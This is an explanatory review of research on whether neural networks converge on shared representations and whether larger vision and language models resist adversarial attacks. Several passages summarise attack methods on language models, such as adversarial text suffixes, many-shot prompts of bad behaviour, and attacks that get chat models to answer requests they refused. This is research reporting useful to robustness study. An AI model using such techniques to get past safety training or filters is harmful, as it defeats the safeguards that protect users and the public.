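The correction removed or reversed the trend in the three families where the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score, but preserved it in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster. When Shi and colleagues chose a middle or final layer in advance, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families. A version of CKA with a chance level of zero also kept its trend.

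This is good evidence that the disappearance depends on the method, but it does not show that global convergence is real. Two of the families contain only three sizes each, too few to rule out chance. Shi and colleagues had also predicted that the LLaMA-1 trend would survive if they calibrated each pair of layers before choosing the best pair, but it did not.

Another of their results casts doubt on local convergence as well. Huh and colleagues had truncated unusually large activations before comparing models. With truncation, the middle layers of BLOOMZ models became more similar to vision models as size increased, with a correlation of 0.84 for neighbour overlap and 0.70 for CKA. Without truncation, they became less similar, with correlations of −0.92 and −1.00.

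Another attempt to find global agreement uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. According to Shi and colleagues, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that these trees become more alike as models grow. But such a tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared. Comparing the trees therefore mostly measures local agreement, and the remaining links had no established trend with model size.

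There is also a theoretical reason why distances might not converge. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. Without a penalty on large weights, none of the 48 pairs they tested at each sample size had closely matching distances, because the reconstruction step can undo a distortion in the representation. With a penalty, the distances matched reliably once there was enough data. So in this simple case, whether distances converge depends on the training method as well as the amount of data.

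### Searching among millions of pictures

The neighbour overlap that remains after calibration was measured on only 1,024 pictures. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) looked for neighbours in much larger collections, keeping the original 1,024 pictures as queries. They compared DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions, with a language model from the OpenLLaMA family. When they searched 15 million pictures from the web instead of the original collection, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for ten neighbours and from 0.058 to 0.001 for one.

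In a small collection, the nearest neighbour may not be very similar. If a picture shows a car and the collection has only one other car, both models will choose it. With a million pictures available, the vision model may choose a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model may choose a caption about the same make of car. In DINOv2, the average similarity between a picture and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.80 to 0.91 (out of 1) when the collection grew to a million.

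Whether overlap rose with the language model's capability also depended on the size of the collection. With a million pictures and ten neighbours, better language models no longer overlapped more with the vision model. But when Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection, both the level of overlap and its rise with capability persisted as the collection grew.

Koepke and colleagues therefore regard the shared "local" structure as a coarse division into categories. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about the nearest 1%, which in a set of 15 million pictures would be 150,000. The neighbourhoods that survive Gröger and colleagues' calibration are about this broad.

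Shi and colleagues reply that a fixed number of neighbours makes the test stricter as the collection grows, which explains at least part of the fall. The boundary around the ten nearest neighbours moves closer to the query, so smaller disagreements between the models can push a neighbour out. As they enlarged the collection from 256 to 16,384 pictures from COCO, a set of photographs with human-written captions, the overlap at ten neighbours between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The typical rates of decline they report imply that overlap falls much more for some pairs of models than for others.

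| Pair of models | Share of the overlap left with 64 times as many pictures |
|---|---|
| Vision model and language model | 9% |
| Two vision models | 42% |
| Two language models that differ only in their random seed | 96% |

The reply is right that 0.135 and 0.008 measure agreement at different scales, and Koepke and colleagues also describe the test as increasingly fine-grained. But if the stricter test explained the whole drop, language models that differ only in their random seed should have lost as much agreement as the other pairs, and they didn't. Vision and language models do disagree about fine detail, and so do different vision models, to a lesser extent.

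Koepke and colleagues also asked whether language models lack visual detail because most captions are short. They gave language models descriptions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet. To measure agreement between two models, they ranked all pairs of pictures by distance in each model and correlated the rankings. Agreement between vision and language models improved until the descriptions reached 100 to 250 words, then stopped well below the level between two vision models. The correlation was only 51–58% of that level, whereas the equivalent figure for CKA was 83–92%. Three directions of variation accounted for about 80% of the CKA score, so CKA may be high because the models agree on a few broad distinctions.

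*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives theoretical conditions under which models trained on different kinds of data must learn the same representations, apart from a rotation. Both kinds of data must depict the same world, and the pairs that each model learns to match must relate the same states of that world. The paper suggests that language models match vision models only partly because these conditions are not fully met.

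### Newer models and better captions

Koepke and colleagues also tested whether similarity keeps rising with capability in newer models. They measured 55 language models with the original method and fitted a line to the models that Huh and colleagues had used. They then used this line to predict the similarity of newer models that beat the best of the old ones on at least one test. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the line predicted worse than guessing the newer models' average for each one. The newer models had become more capable without becoming correspondingly more similar to DINOv2. The old trend partly continued when they measured capability by text prediction or commonsense sentence completion, but many recent models score close to the maximum on such tests.

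Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, suspected that the captions were affecting the measured overlap, because many Wikipedia captions are short and describe little of what is visible in the picture. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, on several sets of captioned pictures, and measured how the overlap correlated with the language models' accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

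| Pictures and captions | Correlation between overlap and MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| CC3M (short, machine-written) | 0.26 |
| Wikipedia (short, noisy) | 0.46 |
| DOCCI (long, detailed, written by people) | 0.66 |
| DOCCI, shortened to a tenth of the length | 0.59 |

The correlation for CC3M could easily be due to chance, but the others are statistically significant. Since shortening the DOCCI captions made little difference, Herbst and colleagues think clean and visually informative captions matter more than long ones. The correlation with GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, was not significant, perhaps because arithmetic has little to do with what pictures show.

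The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Herbst and colleagues included both older and newer models, and a correlation over the whole group can stay positive even if the best models have stopped becoming more similar. Koepke and colleagues looked for such a plateau, but on Wikipedia captions. Checking whether the newest models also level off on DOCCI would help settle the question. Herbst and colleagues also used 1,024 pictures and ten neighbours, so their trend concerns broad neighbourhoods too.

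With good captions, the overlap between vision and language models exceeded 0.3, higher than the overlap between the image and text halves of CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with text. But two models of the same kind reached about 0.5. The similarity between vision and language also seems to occupy a small part of each representation. On Wikipedia pictures, about 100 directions captured most of it, although the language models had between 1,536 and 5,120 dimensions.

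Most of this dispute concerns comparisons between vision and language models. An attack on an image classifier usually transfers to another vision model, and the evidence of high similarity is much stronger for such pairs. Koepke and colleagues found that models of the same kind still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. But convergence requires similarity to rise with size, and for vision models the main evidence of that is still the mixed group of 78.

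### Which features recur, and similarity to brains

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 vision models using 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. They broke down each model's table of similarities between the photographs into 50 dimensions, each of which has high values for a particular group of pictures, such as food or red things. They scored each dimension by how consistently it reappeared in the other models, with 0 meaning no more than chance.

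The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated analyses of a single model typically agreed at 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimensions varied considerably between models. People who looked at the pictures could interpret nearly all the high-scoring dimensions, and 80% of those dimensions grouped pictures at least partly by the kind of object. They found no pattern in 78% of the low-scoring dimensions.

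Neither size nor performance explained which models had more of the shared dimensions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that vision models converge as they grow. Huh and colleagues may have reached a different result because their set included many networks trained on synthetic images, which could have created a contrast between weak and strong models that is missing among ordinary pretrained models.

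The dimensions unique to one model also contributed as much to its table of similarities as the shared ones did. Two vision models can therefore share the concept of food while each relies heavily on patterns that the other lacks and that people can't interpret. An attacker could exploit either kind of dimension, but attacks on the unique ones would be less likely to transfer.

Comparisons with the brain also support convergence. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) compared language and vision models with brain scans of people looking at photographs. The layers most similar to the brain were near the end of vision models and in the middle of language models. The ICML 2026 version covers 630 models with between 1.33 million and 72 billion parameters. Models that performed better were more similar to the brain, with a correlation of 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models.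 During training, similarity to the brain predicted later performance better than performance predicted later similarity.

*Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) found that the vision models most similar to the brain were also more similar to one another. This was not guaranteed, because two models could resemble the brain in different ways. The paper also found that similarity between models rose with their ability to generalise. Mahner and colleagues found that models with more of the shared dimensions were better at predicting human similarity judgements and the activity of neurons in macaque visual cortex. The shared part of these representations is therefore probably more than an accident of engineering. But the correlations show only that better models are closer to the brain than weaker ones, not how close they are.

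### Similarity on inputs found by search

The best-established similarity between models is in which ordinary inputs they represent as broadly near each other. This similarity is strong between models of the same kind and weaker between vision and language models, where it rises with capability, at least among older models. Fine-grained similarity between vision and language models is poor, and global convergence remains unproven. None of these studies measured similarity on adversarial inputs.

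Some evidence suggests that similarity declines on unusual inputs. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* compared language models with text-embedding models, which turn passages into vectors for search, on common English words. The models agreed less on the rarer words, in a pattern consistent with noise proportional to the inverse square root of a word's frequency. By that rule, a word a hundred times rarer would have ten times as much noise in its representation. The paper also predicts hardly any agreement on inputs very different from the training data.

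Adversarial examples would be an odd case for this rule. An altered photograph of a panda almost never occurs in training data, but it differs only slightly from photographs that do. Its pixels are closer to the original's than those of almost any other picture in a collection of 15 million, yet a successful attack may move its representation a long way. The results for rare words and for large collections don't show whether the representation would move to the same place in two different networks.

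A direct test would alter each photograph to fool one network, find the altered photograph's nearest neighbours among ordinary photographs in both networks, and measure how much the two sets of neighbours overlap. If the sceptical view is right, the overlap should be much lower than for unaltered photographs, because the attack would move the photograph's representation in one network and leave it roughly in place in the other. If the networks share their weaknesses, the overlap should remain high, because the representation would move to the same wrong neighbourhood in both. The overlap would also remain high if both networks were robust, since the representation would hardly move in either, so the test would have to report robust accuracy as well.

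## How much robustness model size buys in vision and language

The hopeful view holds only if larger models are harder to fool as well as more alike. Many studies report that they are, but the studies measure different things. Some compare models of different sizes that have no special defence, while others adversarially train models of every size. Figures for commercial chatbots describe a whole product, in which the developer has usually trained the model to refuse harmful requests and may also run filters around it. Models with no special defence are the fairest test of the hopeful view, because it claims that size itself brings robustness.

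### The law of robustness

There is a mathematical reason to expect that small networks can't be robust. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that a network needs many more parameters to fit noisy data smoothly than to fit it at all. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant $L$, the most a network's output can change per unit of change in its input. For a given score, a lower $L$ guarantees that the network withstands larger changes to its input.

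Suppose a network with $p$ parameters learns from $n$ examples that each consist of $d$ numbers, and the labels are partly random. If the network fits the labels more closely than their randomness should allow, then, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

The idea of the proof is easiest to see when the labels are random, each either 1 or −1, and the network has to match all of them:

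1. In many high-dimensional distributions, a smooth function takes almost the same value nearly everywhere. This property, called isoperimetry, means that a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ can't be 1 on a large share of inputs and −1 on another large share. One of the two shares is at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$.
2. The probability that one such function, chosen in advance, matches all $n$ random labels is therefore at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$.
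3. If there are $N$ functions to choose from, the probability that any of them matches is at most $N$ times as large.
4. A network with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ meaningfully different functions. One of them is likely to match the labels only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the formula above.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so $nd$ is about 154 million. A network would need about that many parameters to fit the training labels with an $L$ of about 1. With 6 million parameters, the lower limit on $L$ would be about five times as high. One large study of CIFAR-10 used networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters.

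The 154 million figure is very uncertain, because pictures don't vary equally in all 3,072 directions. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with a smaller effective dimension in place of $d$. Salvatore and colleagues' higher estimate for the photographs of one CIFAR-10 class, about 20, would bring $nd$ down to a million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke assumed an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of values in a picture. They concluded that a robust network might need 10 to 100 billion parameters, at least ten times more than the robustly trained networks of the time had. But they also cite an estimate of about 40 dimensions for ImageNet, which would give about 560 million parameters, within the range already in use. They call the whole exercise "highly speculative".

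The factor $d$ also depends on isoperimetry. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) shows that a somewhat weaker condition is enough if the network isn't too large for the amount of data. Peter reports that without any such condition, the comparable bound that Wu and colleagues proved is only about $\sqrt{n/p}$, which 50,000 parameters would satisfy for CIFAR-10.

Even if the law applies in full, size is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. The law sets a minimum for $L$, and training may produce a network far above it. Peter cites a study by Bombari and colleagues of two simplified kinds of network. One became robust once it had about $nd$ parameters, but the other remained fragile at every size. Most CIFAR-10 networks have well over a million parameters, but without adversarial training they have almost no robust accuracy.

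The law also says nothing about convergence, because it applies to each network separately. Bubeck and Sellke show that about $nd$ parameters can be enough with a function that no one would call a good model of the world. It stores every training picture and places a smooth bump around each one, with the height of the bump set by the label:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} g\big(\lVert x - x_i \rVert\big)\, y_i$$

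Here $g$ falls smoothly from 1 at distance 0 to 0 at distance 1, and the training pictures are at least 1 apart. The function fits every label and changes slowly, so small changes to a training picture won't change how it is classified. But the function has no general representation of dogs, and it gives a score of zero to any picture that isn't near a training picture. A network can therefore be smooth without learning anything that another network would also learn.

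### Ordinary image classifiers

In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested 283 ImageNet networks, nearly all of them without adversarial training. They took 1,000 photographs, each from a different category, and looked for the smallest change to each photograph that would change each network's answer. More accurate networks needed larger changes, with a correlation of 0.70 between accuracy and the average $L_2$ length of the change. The most accurate network, a large vision transformer, needed changes about as large as an adversarially trained ResNet-50 did, and was about 22% more accurate on ordinary photographs.

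This is the best evidence that image models become harder to fool as they improve, but it concerns accuracy more than size. The accurate networks were often larger, but many also had newer designs and more training data. On average, fooling transformers took larger changes to the image than fooling convolutional networks, so part of the trend may come from differences in design.

The measurements are also somewhat uncertain, because the attack took only three steps for each size of change it tried. It may have missed smaller changes that would have worked, and missed more of them in some networks than in others. A very small check with a slower and stronger attack gave a similar pattern. The larger pictures that some of the accurate networks take can't explain the trend. A change spread over more values has a greater $L_2$ length, but the correlation was 0.72 when Linsley and colleagues limited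 the largest change to any single value instead.

A network can require larger changes to fool it and still have low robust accuracy. The attack succeeded on every photograph and every network because it could enlarge the change until it worked. If the smallest successful change grows from a tenth of the usual limit to half of it, the network is five times harder to fool, but its robust accuracy is still zero.

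Linsley and colleagues also compared each attack with a map of the parts of the photograph that people use to recognise the object, such as an animal's face or a car's wheels. Attacks on more accurate networks matched these maps less well (the correlation between accuracy and match was −0.53). The attacks' correlation with the maps was 0.38 for a network with 79% accuracy and −0.15 for the most accurate network, which reached almost 90%. The attacks on the most accurate network therefore tended to change the parts that matter least to people.

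The hopeful view predicted the opposite, that attacks would increasingly have to change what a person sees. Linsley and colleagues did produce this effect by training 14 networks to rely on the same parts of a photograph that people rely on. These networks were no larger than usual, but attacks on them needed fairly large changes and matched the parts people rely on better than attacks on any other network.

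### Adversarial training on CIFAR-10

Among adversarially trained networks, the best robust accuracy on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, rose from 44% for the network in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* to 71% in 2023. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the top results as of July 2026 and how much ordinary accuracy robust networks lose on average compared with normally trained networks of the same or similar design.

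| Pictures and limit | Best robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of that network | Average loss of ordinary accuracy, all robust networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ length 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 8.5 points |

The leaderboard's newest network dates from 2024, so it is a poor guide to what is now possible. On CIFAR-10, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a network by Bartoldson and colleagues first, while Bunzel ranks it behind one by Amini and colleagues. The two networks have the same design and size, but Amini and colleagues added a step after training that simplifies the network's features. The most recent gain, about 1.6 points, therefore did not come from a larger network.

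The earlier gains also had several causes. To separate these causes, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10. They varied the number of parameters from 36 million to 266 million, the training objective, the strength of the training attacks, the length of training and whether the network also learned from a million synthetic images. Synthetic data, the training objective and the number of parameters affected robust accuracy most. Size mattered more when the networks trained on synthetic data.

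They then took the best result at each level of training compute and fitted a curve:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = C \times (\text{compute})^{0.01}$$

With such a small exponent, ten times as much compute would raise robust accuracy from 60% to only 61.4%. Reaching 70% would take about five million times as much, although a small error in the exponent would change that estimate enormously. Details of the training procedure mattered more than a tenfold increase in compute. When Debenedetti and colleagues copied a published method as closely as they could, they got 59.9% instead of the reported 63.6%.

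Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that scale does more when data grow along with the network. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures. With $N$ for the number of parameters and $D$ for the number of training pictures, and with synthetic pictures of perfect quality, they modelled the loss under attack as

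$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

The first term falls as the network grows and the second falls as the data grow, while $E$ stays fixed. If $D$ is small, the second term dominates and a larger network hardly helps. With good synthetic data, the best use of extra compute was to increase network size and the amount of data at about the same rate.

This explains how a smaller network could beat a larger one. The previous record of 70.7% came from a network with 267 million parameters. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a network with 79 million parameters on many more pictures, and reached 71.6%. They then trained a larger network on 500 million samples, with about seven synthetic pictures for every real one, and reached 73.7%. This took much less extra compute than Debenedetti and colleagues' curve implies, probably because the networks behind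 that curve were trained on at most a million synthetic pictures, too few to make full use of their size.

But the returns were still poor. According to Bartoldson and colleagues' model, robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with unlimited compute and perfect synthetic data, whereas ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 is already close to 100%. Matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as they used for their best network.

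### Pictures that no longer fit their labels

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the limit near 90% came more from the attacks than from the networks. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures under attack. Three members of the research team tried to classify the altered versions of these pictures and were right about 64% of the time on average. Assuming they would get the other 7,371 pictures right, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted limit.

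They judged 727 of the altered pictures invalid, meaning that the picture no longer clearly matched its label. In 39% of these, most people gave the same wrong answer as the network. In one example, a horse was altered so much that people disagreed with the label. These pictures are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because the attack changed people's judgement as well as the network's.

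Excluding the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and estimated human accuracy to 96.5%. With or without them, the network reaches about 82% of human accuracy. The invalid pictures make the problem look harder than it is, but they account for only some of the network's failures.

The match between the predicted limit and human performance is less impressive than it looks, because it compares a long extrapolation with the answers of three people, all of whom worked on the project. They were also 25% less accurate on the altered pictures than on the originals, which implies that they got more than one in ten of the originals wrong. Some of their errors therefore came from small, unclear photographs rather than the attack. Nobody had designed the changes to fool people, so the human figure doesn't measure how people would do under an attack aimed at them.

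Still, these results look more like what the hopeful view predicted than the results for ordinary classifiers do. When a network is robust enough, some attacks succeed only by making a horse look like something else. But the network got this property from adversarial training on hundreds of millions of samples. Among the ordinary networks that Linsley and colleagues tested, the better ones moved in the opposite direction.

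### Language models without a special defence

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison of language models by size. It mainly uses Pythia, a family of ten models that share the same design and public training text, so they differ little except in size. It also uses models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters from Qwen2.5, a newer and more capable family.

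In most of the tests, a model chose between two answers. Howe and colleagues replaced each model's final layer with a two-class readout and fine-tuned the model on 20,000 examples of the task. Even the smallest models then did well on several of the tasks when not under attack, so very small models could be compared with large ones.

| Task | What the model decides | Accuracy of the smallest Pythia model (7.6 million parameters) | Accuracy of the largest (11.6 billion) |
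|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| Helpful | Which chatbot reply people found more helpful | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Harmless | Which chatbot reply people found less harmful | 59.4% | 68.8% |
| PasswordMatch | Whether two strings are the same | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| WordLength | Whether the first of two words is longer | 87.6% | 96.0% |

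Howe and colleagues used three automated attacks, each of which adds a short string of text to the input. One chooses the text at random, one chooses it using the model's internal workings, and one chooses it using only the model's outputs. They checked that the added text doesn't change the correct answer.

Larger Pythia models were often more robust, but not on every task. For film reviews, the strongest attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. For spam detection, the success rate was higher against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. For comparing word lengths, size made no difference to robustness, even though the larger models were more accurate.

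The results for Qwen2.5 were even less consistent. Larger models seemed more robust on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam, and the result for helpfulness was unclear. The differences between sizes were also smaller than in Pythia, perhaps partly because the range of sizes was narrower. Howe and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's much larger training set, part of which came from larger models, also played a role.

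The results were more regular on the attacker's side, where more computation smoothly raised the success rate against models of every size. Reaching a given success rate took more attack steps against larger Pythia models, but about the same number against Qwen2.5 models of every size. In both families, attacking a larger model takes more computation because the attacker has to run the model at each step. This helps the defender, but it would be true even if the larger model's concepts were no better.

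Other studies cited by Howe and colleagues have also had mixed results. Ganguli and colleagues (2022) found that larger models were generally harder for people to manipulate, but they compared only three sizes. Anil and colleagues (2024) found that filling a very long prompt with examples of bad behaviour can make a model misbehave, and that this often works better on larger models. Larger models may be more vulnerable to this attack because they are better at learning from the prompt, so increasing a model's size can create weaknesses as well as remove them.

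### Adversarial training in language models

Howe and colleagues then adversarially trained the Pythia and Qwen2.5 classifiers. In each round, they attacked 200 new examples, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. After five rounds, the attack's success rate on several tasks had fallen from more than 90% to less than 20%. With more rounds, it fell below 5% for models of every size.

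Adversarial training had a much larger effect than size. On the spam task, a 50-fold increase in size did not make Pythia any more robust. But adversarial training that used 0.001% as much compute as the model's original training cut the success rate of an attack of fixed strength from 50% to less than 10%.

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach the same robustness, but each round took more compute. Suppose a small model needs ten rounds at one unit of compute each, and a model ten times as large needs five rounds at ten units each. The large model learns from half as many examples but uses five times as much compute. Howe and colleagues generally found this pattern, so larger models are better at learning from attacks but don't take less compute to make robust. They also found that adversarial training helped large and small models proportionally, so where large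 models started with an advantage, training preserved it but did not increase it.

Size helped more when the attack changed. Howe and colleagues trained Pythia models against text added at the end of an email, then tested them with the text inserted 90% of the way through. The large models kept most of their robustness, while the small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. Gleave's remark that training carries over better in larger models is based on this result. It is some of the best evidence for the hopeful view, because a model that had only memorised where the odd text appears should fail when the text moves. But when the text came at the beginning, training did not reliably protect models of any size.

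Larger models gained less than small ones when Howe and colleagues trained both only against random text. The strongest attack's success rate against the small models fell from above 95% to below 75%. The large models were less vulnerable to begin with, but the training did little to help them resist that attack.

To see whether attackers or defenders gain more from extra compute, Howe and colleagues measured how much an attacker must spend to succeed 2% of the time. For any one model, this grew with the amount spent on adversarial training roughly as

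$$\text{attack compute} \propto (\text{training compute})^{s}, \qquad s < 1$$

If $s$ were 0.5, for example, the defender would have to use four times as much compute to double the compute the attacker needs. So the attacker gains if both sides double their compute, and this was true at every model size studied. The curves did shift in the defender's favour as models grew, and Howe and colleagues think that defenders might eventually have the advantage if this continues.

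That forecast is the weakest part of the paper. It extends a trend in classifiers of up to 12 billion parameters to much larger models, and it assumes that attackers will keep using the same methods. The defender gained less when the attack was new. But Howe and colleagues note that some methods of adversarial training use less compute, and these might improve the defender's position without a larger model.

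### Deployed chatbots

Howe and colleagues also tested chat versions of Qwen2.5 on harmful requests. They counted an attack as successful if it made a model answer a request it had previously refused, with GPT-4o as the judge. Here robustness increased with every step up in model size. But the chat versions had gone through safety training, and they think this explains the difference, because larger models learn more from each training example.

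The effect of size is even harder to isolate in commercial products. Howe and colleagues wrote in 2025 that even the most advanced models could still be manipulated through their prompts, despite efforts to prevent it. A developer that reports a lower attack success rate for a new, larger model has probably changed more than the number of parameters. It may have used different data, more safety training and better filters for requests and answers.

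A better filter alone can make a product much more robust. Suppose attacks succeed against a model 20% of the time, and a separate filter blocks 95% of the resulting harmful answers. Attacks on the product then succeed 1% of the time. If the developer switches to a larger model that is just as easy to fool, but also improves the filter so that it blocks 99%, the rate falls to 0.2%. Attacks on the product now succeed one-fifth as often, but the improvement comes entirely from the filter, not from the larger model or its representations.

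Reasoning time causes a similar problem, because many newer models can reason at length before they answer. According to Howe and colleagues, results from Zaremba and colleagues (2025) suggest that more computation during reasoning can reliably improve robustness. A model with the same parameters could then be harder to fool because it has more time to detect an attack. If a larger model also reasons for longer than its predecessor, comparing them can't show whether size or reasoning time made the larger one more robust.

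Measured success rates also depend on how much effort testers put into an attack. More compute steadily raises the success rate, so a model with a 5% rate after a short attack may be weaker than one with a 20% rate after a long attack. A test of size would need several models that differ only in their number of parameters, with the same safety training, the same reasoning time, no filters and the same attack effort. Equal effort could mean equal attempts or equal compute, which differ because each attempt takes more compute against a larger model.

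### Whether the benefit is modest

Increasing model size alone improves robustness modestly on average, but the effect is unreliable in language models. The benefit was large on one task, absent on another and negative over part of the size range on a third. Image classifiers improved more steadily, but still not enough to withstand the usual attacks without adversarial training. With adversarial training, size has a clearer benefit, but only if there is enough data, and the gains require a lot of compute.

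The Pythia results are close to a test of whether similarity and robustness rise together with size. Pythia was the family whose similarity to vision models still rose clearly with size after Shi and colleagues corrected for chance. Over most of the same size range, Pythia models became easier to attack on the spam task but harder to attack on film reviews. If growing similarity brought robustness, they should have become harder to attack on both.

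This comparison is only suggestive. Shi and colleagues used photo captions to measure how similar language models are to vision models, while Howe and colleagues attacked language models that they had trained further to classify emails and reviews. That training may have changed the representations, and differently for each task. A stricter test would measure how similar the resulting classifiers are to one another on the emails and reviews that the attacks start from.

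## Whether similarity causes robustness or robustness causes similarity

Network size affects both similarity and robustness, so the two could rise together without either one causing the other. To test for causation, researchers have to change one and measure the other. Most experiments change robustness, because adversarial training reliably increases it. Far fewer make networks more similar and then test them with adversarial attacks.

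### Image inversion

Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All*, claimed that networks of different designs become more alike as they become more robust. To test this, they needed a measure that would not give two networks a high similarity score for using different features that happen to occur together. Jones's post explaining the method, *a better index of similarity*, gives the example of one network that detects cats by their ears and another by their tails. Most photographs of cats show both, so the two networks score high on the similarity measure CKA.

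Image inversion separates such features in four steps:

1. Choose a target picture, such as a cat, and a seed picture from another class, such as a toucan.
2. Record the first network's representation of the target in the layer before the readout.
3. Adjust the seed's pixels step by step until the network gives it nearly the same representation. With $f$ for the representation, $s$ for the seed and $t$ for the target, this means minimising

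$$\frac{\lVert f(s) - f(t) \rVert_2}{\lVert f(t) \rVert_2}$$

4. Repeat this for many pairs of pictures, then compute the similarity of the two networks on the finished pictures.

Inverting the tail network gives a toucan with a cat's tail. Adding ears would not bring the representation any closer to the target's, so the search doesn't add them. Because the picture has no ears, the ear network doesn't represent it as a cat, and the similarity score falls.

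Jones and colleagues compared networks of nine designs trained on ImageNet. The average CKA between designs was 0.67 on ordinary photographs and much lower on inverted ones. But the more robust a network was, the more similar it was to networks of every other design, including less robust ones. They concluded that robust networks tend toward a universal set of representations. Two of the same researchers had already suggested in *Uncovering Universal Features* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) that the features of one slightly robust network may reveal something about those of every standard network trained on the same kind of data.

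Part of the rise in similarity may come from the method. When the first network is a standard one, the finished picture still looks almost exactly like the toucan, so the search has in effect found an adversarial example. A second network will represent it as a cat only if the attack transfers, and such attacks usually transfer poorly. When the first network is robust, tiny changes no longer work, so the search has to add visible parts of a cat, which any good network is likely to recognise. Similarity on inverted pictures could therefore rise with robustness even if the two networks' representations of ordinary photographs were no more similar than before.

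### Other datasets and other measures

Klabunde and colleagues tested the claim with ordinary and inverted images. They used convolutional networks of up to seven architectures, trained on ImageNet, ImageNet100 (a 100-class subset of ImageNet) or CIFAR-10. The $L_2$ limits in training were 0 (no adversarial training), 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 3, although the highest was 1 for the small CIFAR-10 images. They compared only networks with the same training data and limit.

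They used two measures besides CKA and Jaccard similarity. Procrustes similarity rotates one network's vectors to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap. Representation topology divergence compares the overall shape of two sets of vectors, such as the clusters and loops they form.

| Training data | Similarity on ordinary pictures as robustness rises | Similarity on inverted pictures as robustness rises |
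|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Rises | Rises |
| ImageNet100 | High throughout; only Jaccard similarity has a significant correlation with robustness | Rises |
| CIFAR-10 | Lower than on ImageNet100; only Jaccard similarity has a significant correlation with robustness | Rises |

On ImageNet, the other measures mostly give the same result as CKA. The trend on inverted pictures is consistent across datasets, but the trend on ordinary pictures varies, as we would expect if the inversion method itself produces some of the rise.

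The results on the two smaller datasets are weaker evidence against Jones and colleagues than they first appear. On ImageNet100, similarity was already high without adversarial training and had little room to rise. On CIFAR-10, Klabunde and colleagues used almost the same training settings as for ImageNet, and the networks varied greatly in quality. With a limit of 1, the networks' accuracy on ordinary pictures ranged from 57% to 86%. Such differences in accuracy may be enough to make their representations differ.

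### Robustness or the method that produced it

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) proposed a similar method at about the same time in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*. They ask whether changes that leave one network's representation the same also leave another's the same. Starting from random noise, they search for an image that the first network represents in nearly the same way as a real photograph. They do this for 1,000 photographs, then use CKA to compare the second network's representations of the photographs and the generated images. A score near 1 means that the second network also represents the two sets in nearly the same way.

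They trained pairs of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points. The ranges below cover both directions of each comparison, since either network can serve as the first.

| Pair of networks | CKA on ordinary pictures | Shared invariance | Shared invariance in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard networks | 0.97 | 0.56–0.61 | 0.06–0.09 |
| Two adversarially trained networks | 0.94 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.08–0.10 |
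| One of each | 0.54 | 0.41–0.51 | 0.05–0.07 |

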